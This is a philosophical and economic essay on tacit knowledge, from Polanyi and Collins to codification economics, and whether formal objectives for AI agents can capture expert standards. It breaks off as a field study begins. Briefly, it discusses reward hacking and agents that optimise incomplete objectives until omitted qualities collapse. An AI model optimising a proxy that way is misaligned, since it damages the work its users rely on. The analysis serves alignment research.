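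Thornton traces the problem to Collins's decision to define the explicit in terms of strings (physical patterns) rather than what people can say. Most physical patterns have nothing to do with knowledge. For example, the path of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 into Jupiter followed a pattern that physicists can write down, but nobody's knowledge guided the comet.

This is a good objection to the phrase "less tacit", but Collins's four senses of "explicable" mostly answer it, since an engineer can mechanize typing without explaining it to the typist in words she can use. Collins has trouble only when he combines them into a single scale of tacitness. Both questions are worth asking, because an employer deciding whether to buy the machine needs to know about the task, while a typing teacher needs to know what a good typist can tell a pupil.

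### Polanyi's defenders

Gascoigne and Thornton take from Polanyi the ideas that people know more than they can tell and that knowing is a skilled activity, but they reject much of the rest of his account. Thornton later explained why, using two of Polanyi's examples.

One is a surgeon's knowledge of how the organs fit together inside the body. Polanyi imagined a map of the body made of a thousand thin slices. He argued that a person could know the whole map, and so have data that completely fix the arrangement, without knowing the arrangement itself. Thornton finds this puzzling. If the slices and the information about how they connect fix the arrangement, he sees no reason not to count them as an explicit statement of it. One could reply that the statement is complete but unusable, because no surgeon could operate from a thousand separate drawings. The example would then be a case of the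 middle claim. Software that builds three-dimensional images from scans has since made such data much easier to use.

In the other example, Polanyi picks out his own raincoat from twenty others without being able to say how. He thought that people recognise things by relying on details they are not attending to, and he extended this to every use of a word to describe the world. Thornton objects that if recognising one thing always depended on noticing another, recognising a plain colour would also depend on noticing something else, which seems implausible. He also doubts that the raincoat's owner is inattentive. The owner may be looking straight at the sleeve and shoulder but lack a tailor's vocabulary. He could then say that he knows the coat by "how it looks here".

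Reviewing the book in 2013, the philosopher Esther Meek argued that Gascoigne and Thornton have Polanyi "backwards". In her account, Polanyi held that all knowing is tacit, rather than dividing knowledge into an explicit part and a tacit remainder, because people always attend to one thing by relying on others. A reader, for example, relies on printed words to follow an argument, and loses track of the argument if she attends to the words themselves. On this view, an explicit statement that nobody is relying on is like a hammer lying on a table. Meek therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask whether tacit knowledge measures up to explicit knowledge, and says that Gascoigne and Thornton accept the ideal they set out to challenge. Abida Malik (2021) also argues that tacit knowing runs through all the usual divisions of knowledge.

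Meek says that people can often articulate what they were relying on, though not while they are relying on it. On this reading, "we can know more than we can tell" would be a claim about any one time and would leave open how much people could eventually tell.

### Turner and the fielder

The social theorist Stephen Turner was less sympathetic. In *Tacit Knowledge Meets Analytic Kantianism* (2014), he calls the book "more a redefinition of terms than an account of tacit knowledge". In the full review, in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2014), he returns to Hannah and the bicycle. He argues that Susan's sentence conveys the ability to recognise a way of riding, not the skill that keeps John upright, and that it would convey the same thing if John were a chimpanzee. Turner concludes that Gascoigne and Thornton have taken explicit talk about "ways" of doing things and relabelled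 it as tacit. They acknowledge one drawback themselves, writing that their approach may "render largely irrelevant most of Polanyi's empirical examples".

Turner also questions the dilemma. He argues that it looks serious because philosophers in this tradition define knowledge as justified true belief, and nobody can give a justification without making something explicit. But a baseball player practising throws to first base sees where each ball goes and corrects the next one. His habits are right or wrong according to where the ball lands, whether or not anyone can state what he has learned. The same could apply to the chick sexers, whose accuracy rises with experience to 98%. If such reliable success is enough for knowledge, the first half of the dilemma is much weaker, and Gascoigne and Thornton lose their main reason for rejecting inarticulacy. They would reply that a habit is not yet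 knowledge, because it has no content that the player could offer as a reason. So their conclusion that people can articulate all knowledge depends heavily on a strict view of what counts as knowledge.

McDowell tries to show that skills do have such content. He and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued about Chuck Knoblauch, a second baseman who could no longer throw to first base if he thought about what he was doing. Dreyfus took this as a sign that expert action doesn't involve concepts. McDowell answered that when Knoblauch could still throw well, he was already putting into practice a concept of a thing to do. Turner complains that we couldn't determine who is right from the throws themselves.

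A further objection is that know-how is not propositional at its core, so no sentence, even one containing "this", could be what a skilled person knows. Suppose one person cycles past some beginners while another tells them, "This is how you ride a bicycle." The beginners hear the same words and see the same demonstration as if the rider had spoken, but the speaker may be unable to ride. Being able to say the sentence is therefore a separate skill from riding. People also speak without first consulting a sentence about how to speak. If every skill needed a sentence at its core, speaking would need one too, and the regress would start again.

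Gascoigne and Thornton can accept some of this, since they say that the content of know-how is conceptual and that words alone cannot capture it. A further question is whether someone must be able to speak to have a concept. A small child who hasn't learned to talk may sort bricks by colour quite reliably. If having a concept doesn't require being able to say anything, then showing that know-how is conceptual doesn't show that people can articulate it.

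### Whether "like this" puts anything into words

The principle of articulacy depends on the claim that someone who says "like this" during a demonstration has articulated what she knows. Without the demonstration, the words convey almost nothing. This suggests that they substitute for articulation, and that saying "that shade" is much like handing over a paint sample.

For many demonstrations, this underrates what the words contribute. An onlooker at the stove can see the sauce's colour and stiffness, how fast the cook is whisking and how she holds the pan. When she says "that degree of stiffness", she tells him which of these matters. Without that comment, he could have watched the colour and learned the wrong thing. A bare "like this" contributes much less and may add nothing to a silent performance. Articulation by demonstration is therefore a matter of degree. One could estimate how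 much the words contribute by teaching one group with commentary and another without it, then comparing what they can do.

How well it works also depends on what the pupil needs to learn. Hannah will not learn to balance by watching John, however carefully Susan describes what he is doing. But if the knowledge is the ability to recognise a good result, a pupil who comes to recognise one has learned it. The principle of articulacy is therefore more plausible for judging work than for doing it. A senior editor who puts two drafts side by side and says "this one, because of how it gets from here to here" has conveyed part of her standard, although the same words would mean little in a style guide.

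The requirement that the pupil have "eyes to see" is harder to defend. If a demonstration fails, Gascoigne and Thornton can always say that the pupil was not ready, so no failure will count against their principle unless someone can tell in advance which pupils are ready. Without such a check, the principle is more a statement of what they are willing to call knowledge than a prediction of whether a particular expert will succeed in explaining herself. If the trainee sees no difference between the two drafts, the editor may have articulated her knowledge by their standard and still have taught him nothing.

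## Tacitness as a matter of cost and audience

An editor who can't explain what she knows to one trainee might do better with another afternoon, or with a trainee who had already spent a year on a newspaper. Some economists and social theorists think most tacit knowledge is like this. They treat tacitness as a circumstance that depends on the cost of stating the knowledge and on who would have to understand the statement.

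### What articulation costs

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter took this view in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) to explain why firms in the same industry differ. Standard theory treated a firm's methods as a set of blueprints, so that whatever one firm could produce, another could too. Nelson and Winter argued that much of what a firm can do consists of skills and routines that people carry out without deliberating and that no blueprint contains. Foss (2001), in *The Problem With Bounded Rationality*, suggests that such tacit knowledge may be enough to explain why firms adapt slowly, because communication takes a lot of effort when their members know different things tacitly.

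Nelson and Winter thought that the useful question in most situations is whether articulating knowledge takes so much time, money or effort that people leave it tacit. For their purpose, they didn't need to decide whether anyone could articulate it in principle. The middle claim, that knowledge is inarticulable in practice, then means that stating it would take more of these resources than anyone is willing to spend.

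### The codebook nobody opens

Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, develop this into what they call "the skeptical economist's guide" to tacit knowledge. They think economists have fallen into the habit of calling any uncodified knowledge tacit. Their main tool is the idea of a *codebook*, which Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* explains as an "authorized dictionary" for interpreting messages and documents. Examples would be a newspaper's style manual and the standard symbols for circuit diagrams.

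Cowan and colleagues divide knowledge into three groups. The first is codified knowledge, which people have articulated and recorded in a codebook they still consult. The second is knowledge that nobody could articulate, which they set aside as "not very interesting". The third is knowledge that people could articulate but apparently haven't. Cowan and colleagues' most original point is that some of this third kind does have a codebook, but a group knows it so well that nobody opens it any more, so an outsider sees no sign of it. Their example of such a *displaced codebook* is a team of scientists in a highly codified field, who leave its contents unspoken "unless some dispute or memory problem arises". They argue that many studies that seem to show the importance of tacit knowledge have looked too casually at such groups.

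Research on expertise gives this view some support. Gourlay describes studies of doctors who learned biomedical facts explicitly, later made diagnoses without consciously using them, and went back to them when a quick judgement seemed not to work. Anyone who watched only the easy cases would have called the knowledge tacit. But people can't always recover what they once learned explicitly. Gourlay also mentions experienced typists who can't put the keys of a typewriter back in the right places, although they must once have learned where the keys were. A diagram of the keyboard would solve that problem, but going back to the textbook may not give a doctor whatever made her quick judgements good, since years of seeing patients may have taught her things the textbook never contained.

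When a group really has no codebook, Cowan and colleagues think its members have no reason to write down what they are doing as long as they agree about it. If they disagree, a body with authority over them, such as a trade association, can settle the dispute by writing a rule. Without such a body, the members tend to follow a guru.

### When writing it down pays

Cowan and colleagues say that people codify knowledge when they expect the benefits to exceed the costs. Suppose a printing firm has an old labelling machine that often jams, and only one operator, Ruth, knows how to clear it. Each new employee has to spend several hours learning from her, which costs the firm £300 in their combined time. A written guide with photographs would reduce this to £100. The firm expects to train six more people before it scraps the machine in three years, so the guide would save it £1,200. But paying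 a technical writer to watch Ruth, write the guide and test it would cost £1,500, and updates would cost another £100 a year. The total of £1,800 exceeds the saving, so the firm leaves the procedure unwritten.

Then the firm finds a tool that turns video into draft instructions. Ruth clears a few jams while talking to a camera, and the writer needs only eight hours to correct and test the draft. Including £50 for the tool, the guide now costs £450 to write instead of £1,500, and the total cost falls to £750. Writing the guide now leaves the firm £450 better off, although Ruth's knowledge hasn't changed.

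In general, codifying pays when

n × s > W + U

where n is the number of people who will use the guide, s is the saving for each of them, W is the cost of writing it and U is the cost of keeping it up to date. With the old method, the firm would have needed more than nine trainees to justify the guide. With the new one, four are enough.

Kimble's discussion of these costs shows why a cheaper tool helps more in some cases than in others. If nobody has described the activity before, W includes the cost of inventing concepts and vocabulary and settling arguments about them. Later guides cost less because they can reuse the vocabulary. U is small for a stable physical process and large when the knowledge depends on social arrangements that keep changing. Some people also have reasons not to write things down, whatever the cost. A firm that documents its best methods makes them easier for rivals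 to copy, and Ruth may suspect that the guide will make her easier to replace.

### What the cost model takes for granted

The calculation assumes that a trainee can use the guide. If one step is to ease the roller back until it gives, and the trainee can't tell when it has given, the £200 saving may disappear. Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) make a similar criticism in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, arguing that any discussion of codification has to distinguish knowledge about the world (know-what) from skills and competence (know-how). The position of the roller is know-what, and easing it back properly is know-how. They add that most useful knowledge mixes what people can codify with what they can't, and that it tends to lose some of its original characteristics when codified.

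Nightingale (2003), in *If Nelson and Winter are only half right about tacit knowledge*, rejects the division of knowledge into tacit and codified. He draws on the philosopher John Searle to connect tacit knowledge with brain processes, subjective mental states and speech acts. On this view, a text has no effect until somebody understands it, and that understanding is not another text. Kimble cites a related objection by Paul Duguid. A codebook must either explain itself, which is circular, or depend on a second codebook to explain it, which leads to the same regress that Wittgenstein described for rules.

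The cost model may also be circular. Cowan and colleagues set inarticulable knowledge aside at the start, so everything they discuss is articulable by definition, and it isn't surprising that they find cost to be the obstacle. An economist can then explain any procedure that nobody has managed to write down by saying that it must have been too expensive. One way to avoid this is to estimate the cost before anyone tries. If the firm budgets £750 for the guide and spends £5,000, and trainees still need just as long with Ruth, the cost of writing is probably not the main obstacle.

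Johnson and colleagues also object to what they see as an unstated assumption that codification is always progress. This seems a little unfair, because Cowan and colleagues acknowledge that too much codification can tie an organisation to obsolete ways of thinking. *The “codification debate” revisited* (Balconi, Pozzali and Viale, 2007) says the debate seemed "to have reached an impasse". Both sides can be right about Ruth's machine, because they were partly answering different questions. Cowan and colleagues wanted to know why a given piece of knowledge is not written down, and their critics wanted to know what a reader needs besides the text.

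### Can tacit knowledge be converted?

The management writers Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi made a more ambitious claim. In *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), they argued that firms create new knowledge by converting tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge and back again. An apprentice picks up tacit knowledge by working beside a master (socialisation). A team puts some of it into words, models or metaphors (externalisation) and joins it to other explicit knowledge (combination). Staff then absorb the result until it becomes second nature (internalisation). Their best-known example is a bread-making machine, which engineers designed after a colleague had trained with a hotel baker. *The Trouble with ‘Tacit Knowledge’*, a critical article, counted more than 25,000 citations of the book on Google Scholar, far more than for Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations*.

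Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, denies that anyone can convert tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. He starts from Polanyi's point that people attend to one thing by relying on their awareness of other things. If a pianist attends to her fingers instead of the music, her playing becomes clumsy, and she is no longer doing what she was trying to describe. Tsoukas argues that reflecting afterwards doesn't solve this problem, because she can then put only the technical part of her skill into rules. The rest is "ineffable" and shows only in how she plays. He therefore holds that part of every skill is tacit in the strong sense.

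But he thinks skilled people can still say "look at this" or "compare this to that" to help a learner notice something already in view. Gascoigne and Thornton describe a similar practice, which they call articulating knowledge in context-dependent terms, but they deny that anything ineffable remains.

Tsoukas gives a good reason why the pianist can't describe her fingering while she plays, but someone else might be able to describe it, for example by watching a slowed-down film. He accepts that people can focus on different things in different situations, so that a driver changes gear without thinking about the gears while a mechanic studies them. But he argues that the mechanic's knowledge can't replace the driver's, which seems true of driving. His view is hard to test, though, because anything people manage to state will count as the technical part of the knowledge, and whatever they haven't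 stated will count as the ineffable part.

In *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, a reply to critics, Nonaka and von Krogh (2009) defend conversion but concede that it has limits. They place knowledge on a continuum from tacit to explicit, and say that knowledge at the tacit end is built into the body, with "no possibility" of representing it in language, drawings or manuals. Knowledge closer to the middle can become more explicit, but putting it into words also changes and enriches it. They describe a diesel engine manufacturer where senior designers had an overview of how the parts of a complex design fitted together. When some of them left, costly oversights became more frequent. Researchers introduced a simple measure of how confident designers were that each design parameter was mature, which gave experienced and new designers a way to discuss their work. This new measure did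 part of the job of the senior designers' overview without describing what they knew.

If that is what "conversion" means, Nonaka and von Krogh's view is close to Tsoukas's. All three accept that words can't represent some of what a skilled person knows and that people can still talk usefully about skills. The evidence for conversion in the original, stronger sense is weak. Nonaka and von Krogh cite a survey that asked 105 managers in Japanese firms how much time they spent on activities of each of the four kinds of conversion. All four helped to explain differences in knowledge creation, although dialogue and metaphor were not important for externalisation, contrary to Nonaka's prediction. But a survey of how managers spend their time can't show whether what they wrote down was what they had known tacitly.

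### Closing a gap for someone

*The Trouble with ‘Tacit Knowledge’* quotes the philosopher Larry Laudan, who takes the opposite view to Tsoukas. Laudan called Polanyi's claim that scientists can never make their methods fully explicit "unargued hogwash". He argued that if scientists use methods, someone can in principle describe them, like other facts about the world. He may be right, but a correct description may still be useless to the person who needs it, as Polanyi's bicycle formula is to a learner.

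For Stephen Turner, who was so critical of Gascoigne and Thornton's book, making something explicit means closing a particular gap for a particular audience. The owner of the old house tells a guest to lift the handle before locking the back door. A guest who has never used that kind of lock might also need to hear which way the key turns. A locksmith might ask why the handle needs lifting, and the owner might have to look at the hinges before answering. She produces each answer when somebody needs it, rather than reading it from a list already in her head. On this account, there is no fixed stock of tacit knowledge for explanations to use up.

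Gourlay reports that a lime kiln operator broke off an interview because the kiln didn't "sound right". When someone later pressed him to explain, he said it was "nothing an engineer would believe". The remark seems to be about his audience, so he might have told another operator more. But he might also have had nothing to add, and we can't tell which from the interview.

Turner's account explains why the same sentence can be a complete explanation for one listener and useless to another. It also makes trouble for the strong claim that there is some knowledge no one could state completely. If a statement is complete only for a particular audience, the strong claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies who has to understand the statement and what they have to be able to do with it. But Turner's account doesn't guarantee that every listener can be given a complete explanation, because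 a listener may lack an ability that no explanation can supply.

### What better tools would change

If tools for recording and explaining work keep improving for another ten years, Cowan and colleagues would expect Ruth's firm to write down more of its procedures, starting with stable ones that it often has to teach. Procedures that keep changing, or that someone gains by keeping secret, would come last. Johnson and colleagues and Nightingale would also expect more guides, but they would expect the firm to still need people with the skill to use them. If it dismissed everyone who had ever cleared a jam by hand, the remaining staff might not be able to use the guides.

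Nonaka and Takeuchi's theory implies that better tools should speed up externalisation, at least until the only tacit knowledge left is the bodily skills that Nonaka and von Krogh describe. Tsoukas would expect tools to help Ruth point things out, so that trainees might learn faster, but they would still have to pick up some things by practice. On Turner's account, the firm would keep closing gaps and finding new ones. Recruits who had never handled machinery would need to be told things that Ruth had never had to say, and so would a programmer who wanted a robot to clear the jams.

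Comparing these predictions requires holding the audience and the task fixed while the tools improve, which researchers can now attempt with language models as the readers. At the firm, researchers could measure how long trainees with similar experience still needed beside Ruth after reading each new version of the guide. If the time kept falling towards zero, the cost view would look right about this procedure. If it levelled off at two hours, however much the firm spent on the guide, Johnson and colleagues would have the better case. That would not prove that the rest is ineffable, because the next tool might reduce the time again.

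## Which version the case against formal objectives needs

Ruth's firm can manage with an incomplete guide, because a trainee who gets stuck can ask her. An agent that optimises a formal objective usually has nobody to ask. The argument that tacit knowledge rules out formal objectives has five steps:

1. People judge valuable work partly by tacit standards.
2. A formal objective can contain only what someone has codified.
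3. So any formal objective for valuable work leaves out part of the standard.
4. An agent that optimises an objective with part of the standard missing will do bad work.
5. So nobody can write an adequate formal objective for valuable work.

How much this argument proves depends on what "tacit" means in step 1. Step 4 needs separate support because it is a claim about what optimisation does to anything an objective leaves out.

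### If nobody has stated the standard yet

If "tacit" means unarticulated, the argument shows only that the formal objectives people have written so far are incomplete, which is no reason against writing better ones. The senior editor may never have mentioned that every table needs a date, but someone can ask her and add a check.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, use "tacit knowledge" mostly in this sense. They study coding agents on specialised software projects, and blame many of the agents' failures on conventions that developers pick up by working on a project and rarely write down. In one task, an agent had to set up a system that finds documents relevant to a user's question. The project puts every question into a standard template before comparing it with the documents, so the documents have to go into the same template. The agent missed this convention, which is not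 stated anywhere in the code, and one other. Its program ran without errors but failed every test.

The agent passed 19.1% of the tasks in the benchmark. Giving it all the code each task depended on improved the pass rate by only about a fifth, so Jiang and colleagues had it practise by rewriting functions that already existed in the project, comparing its results with the originals and extracting short notes from the differences. With these notes, it passed 32.1% of the tasks. Two engineers checked 75 of the notes and rated their truthfulness at 4.28 out of 5 on average.

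Jiang and colleagues call it "impractical" to make developers write out every such constraint, which sounds like the middle claim. But their system writes many of them down, so that part of the knowledge was only unarticulated. The agent still failed two thirds of the tasks, and we can't tell from the experiment how many of those failures came from knowledge that is harder to state. Automatic tests scored every task, so a formal objective for working code already existed, even though the knowledge an agent needed to meet it was tacit.

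*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) makes the weak claim about prompts. It describes a prompt as a lossy version of what the user wants that leaves out requirements the user never stated, constraints the user took for granted and alternatives the user rejected without recording why. A user could state any of these, though probably not all of them in advance.

### If nobody could ever state it

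The strong claim would make the conclusion permanent, because no formal objective could ever contain the whole standard. The usual argument for it is the regress of rules, but the regress applies just as well to instructions that people follow without trouble. "Add 2 each time" can be misunderstood in endless ways, yet programmers still write programs that add 2. The regress therefore can't explain why editing is harder to specify than adding.

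The regress is also about understanding, and a computer can run a program without understanding it. In Collins's terms, it responds mechanically. The danger with a formal objective is that its verdicts will differ from the editors' on some reports, and the regress gives no particular reason to expect that. The regress seems more relevant to rubrics, because a judge has to interpret a rubric's words.

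It is also hard to show that no program could match the editors. The number of possible reports under 3,000 words is finite, so if the editors would give a settled verdict on each, some program would return the same verdicts, if only by looking them up in a huge table. Nobody could write out that table, but a much shorter program might give the same verdicts, and the strong claim needs an argument that no such program exists. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related dispute. David Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that maximising a reward function can fully describe human preferences, and later researchers challenged some formal versions of this claim. Even if a suitable function exists, it doesn't follow that anyone can write it.

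Few recent authors defend the strong claim, though Cheng does in places. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) uses equally strong language, calling it "impossible to enumerate all possible uses and outputs" of a model. But the reason it gives is that the models are probabilistic and general-purpose, which would be a problem even if every user could say exactly what they wanted.

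### If nobody can state it with present means

On the middle reading, nobody can write a complete formal objective for the work with the means available now. This is enough for most practical decisions. An organisation that has to direct an agent this year needs to know what it can specify this year, whatever editors may be able to specify in 2040. But the middle reading doesn't justify giving up research on specification.

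Most recent papers need only this version. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) calls a complete specification of preferences "impractical, if not impossible", but its argument does not depend on impossibility. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes that human preferences are "too complex to codify", and later adds "in practice". *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour* (Yuan, 2026) describes expert reasoning as "difficult to reduce to explicit rules".

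*The Digital Apprentice* uses stronger wording, and adds that any finite record of an expert's work fits many accounts of how she decides. But the system it proposes would make sense on the middle claim alone, because it doesn't depend on whether the professional's remaining knowledge will stay tacit for ever. A professional first defines six qualities of good work, such as whether the advice gives a realistic next step and whether it sounds like her. A language model scores the agent's drafts on these qualities, and she corrects the mistakes. The agent only observes at first. It gains more freedom on a particular skill when it needs few corrections and a person approves the change, and it loses that freedom automatically if quality drops. In a small trial, the average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the professional's methods were added to the system, although a language model gave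 the scores.

### A standard that people can show but not codify

Gascoigne and Thornton's contrast between articulating and codifying suggests a fourth version of the argument. A program has to run without the editor there to point at examples, so a formal objective can use only what she can codify. If she can't codify her standard, the objective will be incomplete, even if she can explain the standard to a trainee by pointing to two drafts. A critic of formal objectives therefore doesn't need to claim that the editor knows something nobody could ever tell.

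This is the most promising version for anyone who wants a lasting conclusion, but it has a gap. Even if people cannot completely codify *all* knowledge, as Gascoigne and Thornton claim, they may still be able to codify the standard for a good report well enough for the purpose. The critic therefore needs evidence about this particular standard, for example that trainees learn it quickly at the editor's desk while equally experienced readers keep failing to learn it from her written guides.

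The argument also applies only to goals that someone has to codify. When an editor compares two drafts and says "this one", she produces the kind of example used to train a reward model. If her standard can't be codified, that is a reason to collect such examples, but it doesn't show that an agent can't have her standard as its goal.

### What an omission can cost

In either version of the argument, an incomplete objective is a problem only if the omissions matter. A theorem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 gives conditions under which omissions matter a great deal. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes that people care about, each measured by a number. People want more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one means lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The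 agent's objective omits at least one attribute and increases with each of the others, and the agent optimises it as far as it can.

A preliminary result is that if the agent settles in a final state, every attribute left out of its objective will be at its lowest value. If one of them were any higher, the agent wouldn't have settled, because it could score better by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on an attribute the objective includes.

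Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, which can stand for the accuracy (x) and readability (y) of a report. The report's value is x + y, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the editing budget requires

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra point of accuracy or readability therefore uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. A report that starts with 3 points for each has a value of 6. The highest value the budget allows is about 6.64, with about 3.32 points for each.

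Suppose the agent's objective includes only accuracy, and the agent cuts readability only when it has to. Accuracy can first rise to 3.58 while readability stays at 3, which brings the value to 6.58. After that, accuracy can improve only if readability falls. When accuracy reaches 4, readability is down to 2 and the value is back to 6. The agent finishes with an accuracy of about 4.25 and a readability of zero, so the report's value is about 4.25, much less than at the start. But a report that started with 2 points for each, and a value of 4, would end up slightly better than it began.

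The main theorem is about how bad the result can get. It assumes *compactness*, which roughly means that if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you eventually reach a state that is either beyond the available resources or below whatever level of value you chose. Under this assumption, optimizing any incomplete objective will lower the value to any level you name, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If readability could fall to −10, for example, accuracy would still stop at about 4.32, and the report would end with a value of about −5.7.

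Neth points out that the theorem doesn't show that things will get worse, because the omitted attribute's minimum may be too high, as it is for the report that starts at 2 and 2. Compactness also excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, although omissions can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's alternative condition, *Actual Balance*, is easier to check. It holds if some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. In that case, full optimisation leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The report that starts at 3 and 3 meets this condition and the one that starts at 2 and 2 doesn't, so an incomplete objective is more dangerous for work that is already good.

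These results assume that the agent optimises as far as possible, and Neth stresses that they concern the long run. Reviewers also questioned whether the theorem applies to current real-world settings, according to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). *The Policy Cliff* (2025) shows a milder result for language models, in which a policy that is optimal for an incomplete reward is suboptimal for the complete one. Such a policy might still be much better than having no agent.

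The theorem doesn't depend on why an attribute is missing. The harm to the report is the same whether the editors forgot to mention readability, lacked the resources to define it or could never have defined it. So the theorem supports step 4 of the argument when its conditions hold, but it doesn't support any claim about tacit knowledge.

Mentioning every attribute isn't enough either. Cross and colleagues prove that an objective can include everything people care about and still lead to a bad outcome because it gets the trade-offs wrong. For example, a restaurant's agent that cares about both customer satisfaction and the number of meals might sacrifice satisfaction completely. In the editing example, an objective of 10x + y would take the report from 6 to about 5.05. An editor might well be able to list her criteria without being able to say how much of one she would give up for another.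 (Cross and colleagues show only that such objectives exist, and don't estimate how likely an agent is to have one.)

### Getting by with an incomplete objective

People often get good results from incomplete instructions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares AI objectives to contracts, which economists and lawyers have long treated as incomplete. A building contract can't cover every circumstance, but it can limit what the builder may do, and the client can visit the site and object.

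One way to limit an agent is to stop it from changing anything its objective doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the omitted attributes stay constant, and the objective values the others as people do, then any gain on the objective is a real gain. In the example, holding readability at 3 would give a report worth 6.58, close to the best possible. An editor could allow the agent to change only the figures in a report, and a program could check this by comparing the two versions. She wouldn't have to define readability. But then the agent can't improve the prose, and a corrected figure may make the sentence around it false. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that in less tidy settings it is hard to hold a large and unknown set of attributes constant.

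Another way is to revise the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can get steady improvement if they update the objective often enough to keep it focused on the attributes that currently matter most. The agent must also avoid wasting resources and work slowly enough for people to react. Neth objects that this requires people to measure how much each attribute matters, and that people who could do that would hardly need an incomplete objective. A more modest approach is to stop the agent when things seem to be getting worse overall, improve the objective and start again. This doesn't guarantee the best result, but it only requires someone who can tell better from worse. An editor who has never managed to define readability could still stop the agent soon after it began to damage the report.

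A learned reward model avoids step 2 of the argument, because nobody has to codify anything. But the model can still make mistakes, and even rare ones may matter. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches, which have four possible settings between them. If an objective matches human values for three settings but gives its highest score to the one in which two trains collide, an agent that optimises it will cause the collision.

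Marklund and colleagues argue that any fixed objective that scores outcomes has this problem if the agent is capable enough, whether someone wrote the objective in code or a model learned it from human choices. They calculate how much information about people's preferences the objective must carry to be safe:

information ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any single outcome it tries for. D measures how far the lowest value people would accept is from roughly what they would get if the agent pursued an arbitrary goal. If those values are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a million, the objective must carry at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes.

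That is no more than the text of a short book. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive. Their rough guess is that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes because most would turn out to be unattainable. But the theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. An editor's opinions of different reports are surely related, so she might need to convey much less. Marklund and colleagues also prove that even an objective with little information can be beneficial if something limits how hard the agent optimises it.

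Yuan raises a different doubt about learning from choices, that experts can make the same choice for different reasons. This is a serious problem for modeling how an expert thinks. But a reward model only has to score new work as the expert would, so a difference in reasons matters only where it would change the score.

### The case for writing the standard down

In *4D-ARE*, Yu and Zhao (2026) defend explicit specification, though not formal objectives in the strict sense. They describe an agent that helped a bank's managers review their staff's performance. When a manager asked why one region had met only 80% of its target, the agent gave more figures without explaining the cause. Yu and Zhao blame themselves, because nobody had specified what the agent should reason about.

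Yu and Zhao write that experts "cannot articulate the causal chain" behind such judgements and say things like "I just see the pattern". But Yu and Zhao then draw out much of that chain through interviews and workshops. The resulting specification lists twelve questions that managers care about, and traces a shortfall in deposits back to how often staff visit customers, how many products those customers hold and whether the branch has enough staff. It also includes rules, such as never making recommendations about anyone's pay or promotion. Yu and Zhao say that this "makes tacit expert reasoning explicit", so their "cannot" seems to mean only that experts can't explain themselves when asked directly.

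The evidence is limited because Yu and Zhao report only one pilot, with examples constructed for demonstration, and they didn't test whether the causal chain matches how the experts think. Much of the specification also becomes a prompt that a language model interprets, which makes it more like a rubric than a program.

Even so, there is a good case for making as much of an objective formal as possible. A team can read a formal objective, argue about it and find the line that caused a mistake, which is much harder with a learned reward model. A program also applies the same test every time with little effort, while two judges may interpret the same rubric differently. And some requirements are worth checking even if the rest of the standard stays tacit. For example, a report is better if every figure matches its source. Someone who defends formal specification on these grounds can accept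 the middle claim in full, because they only have to show that the formal part helps and that something else protects what it leaves out, not that the objective is complete.

The conclusions that people draw about formal objectives therefore need different claims and different evidence:

| Conclusion | Version required | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Current formal objectives for this work are incomplete | Weak | Agents meet the objective, but experts reject the results |
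| An organisation shouldn't rely on a formal objective alone for this work at present | Middle, and the omissions must do harm | Competent people with good tools and enough time fail to write an adequate objective, and agents that optimise their best attempt do worse work than agents with other kinds of goal |
| Formal objectives will keep missing something that experts can convey on the spot | The standard is uncodifiable, even if people can articulate it | Trainees learn the standard from demonstrations, while equally experienced readers can't learn it from successive written versions, and there is a reason to expect this to continue |
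| Nobody will ever write a complete formal objective for this work | Strong, at least about codifying | An argument about this particular standard that covers every possible tool, since past failures aren't enough |
| Optimising an incomplete objective will leave people worse off than before | None, because any omission could have this effect | The omitted quality is good at the start, can fall a long way and competes for resources with what the objective mentions, and nobody stops the agent in time |
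| Even a learned reward model can't capture the standard | None of these versions is enough | Models keep failing to predict experts' consistent judgements of new work, however many examples they learn from |

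## Field studies of how unwritten know-how is passed on, lost and written down

The best evidence for the middle claim, that some knowledge is impossible to state with present means, is that competent people sometimes try to learn a technique from written instructions and fail. Sociologists have recorded several such failures in laboratories, where it is fairly easy to tell whether someone has learned a technique because the apparatus either works or doesn't.

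### Copying the TEA laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) is a study of British physicists who were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970, after keeping it secret for two years. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

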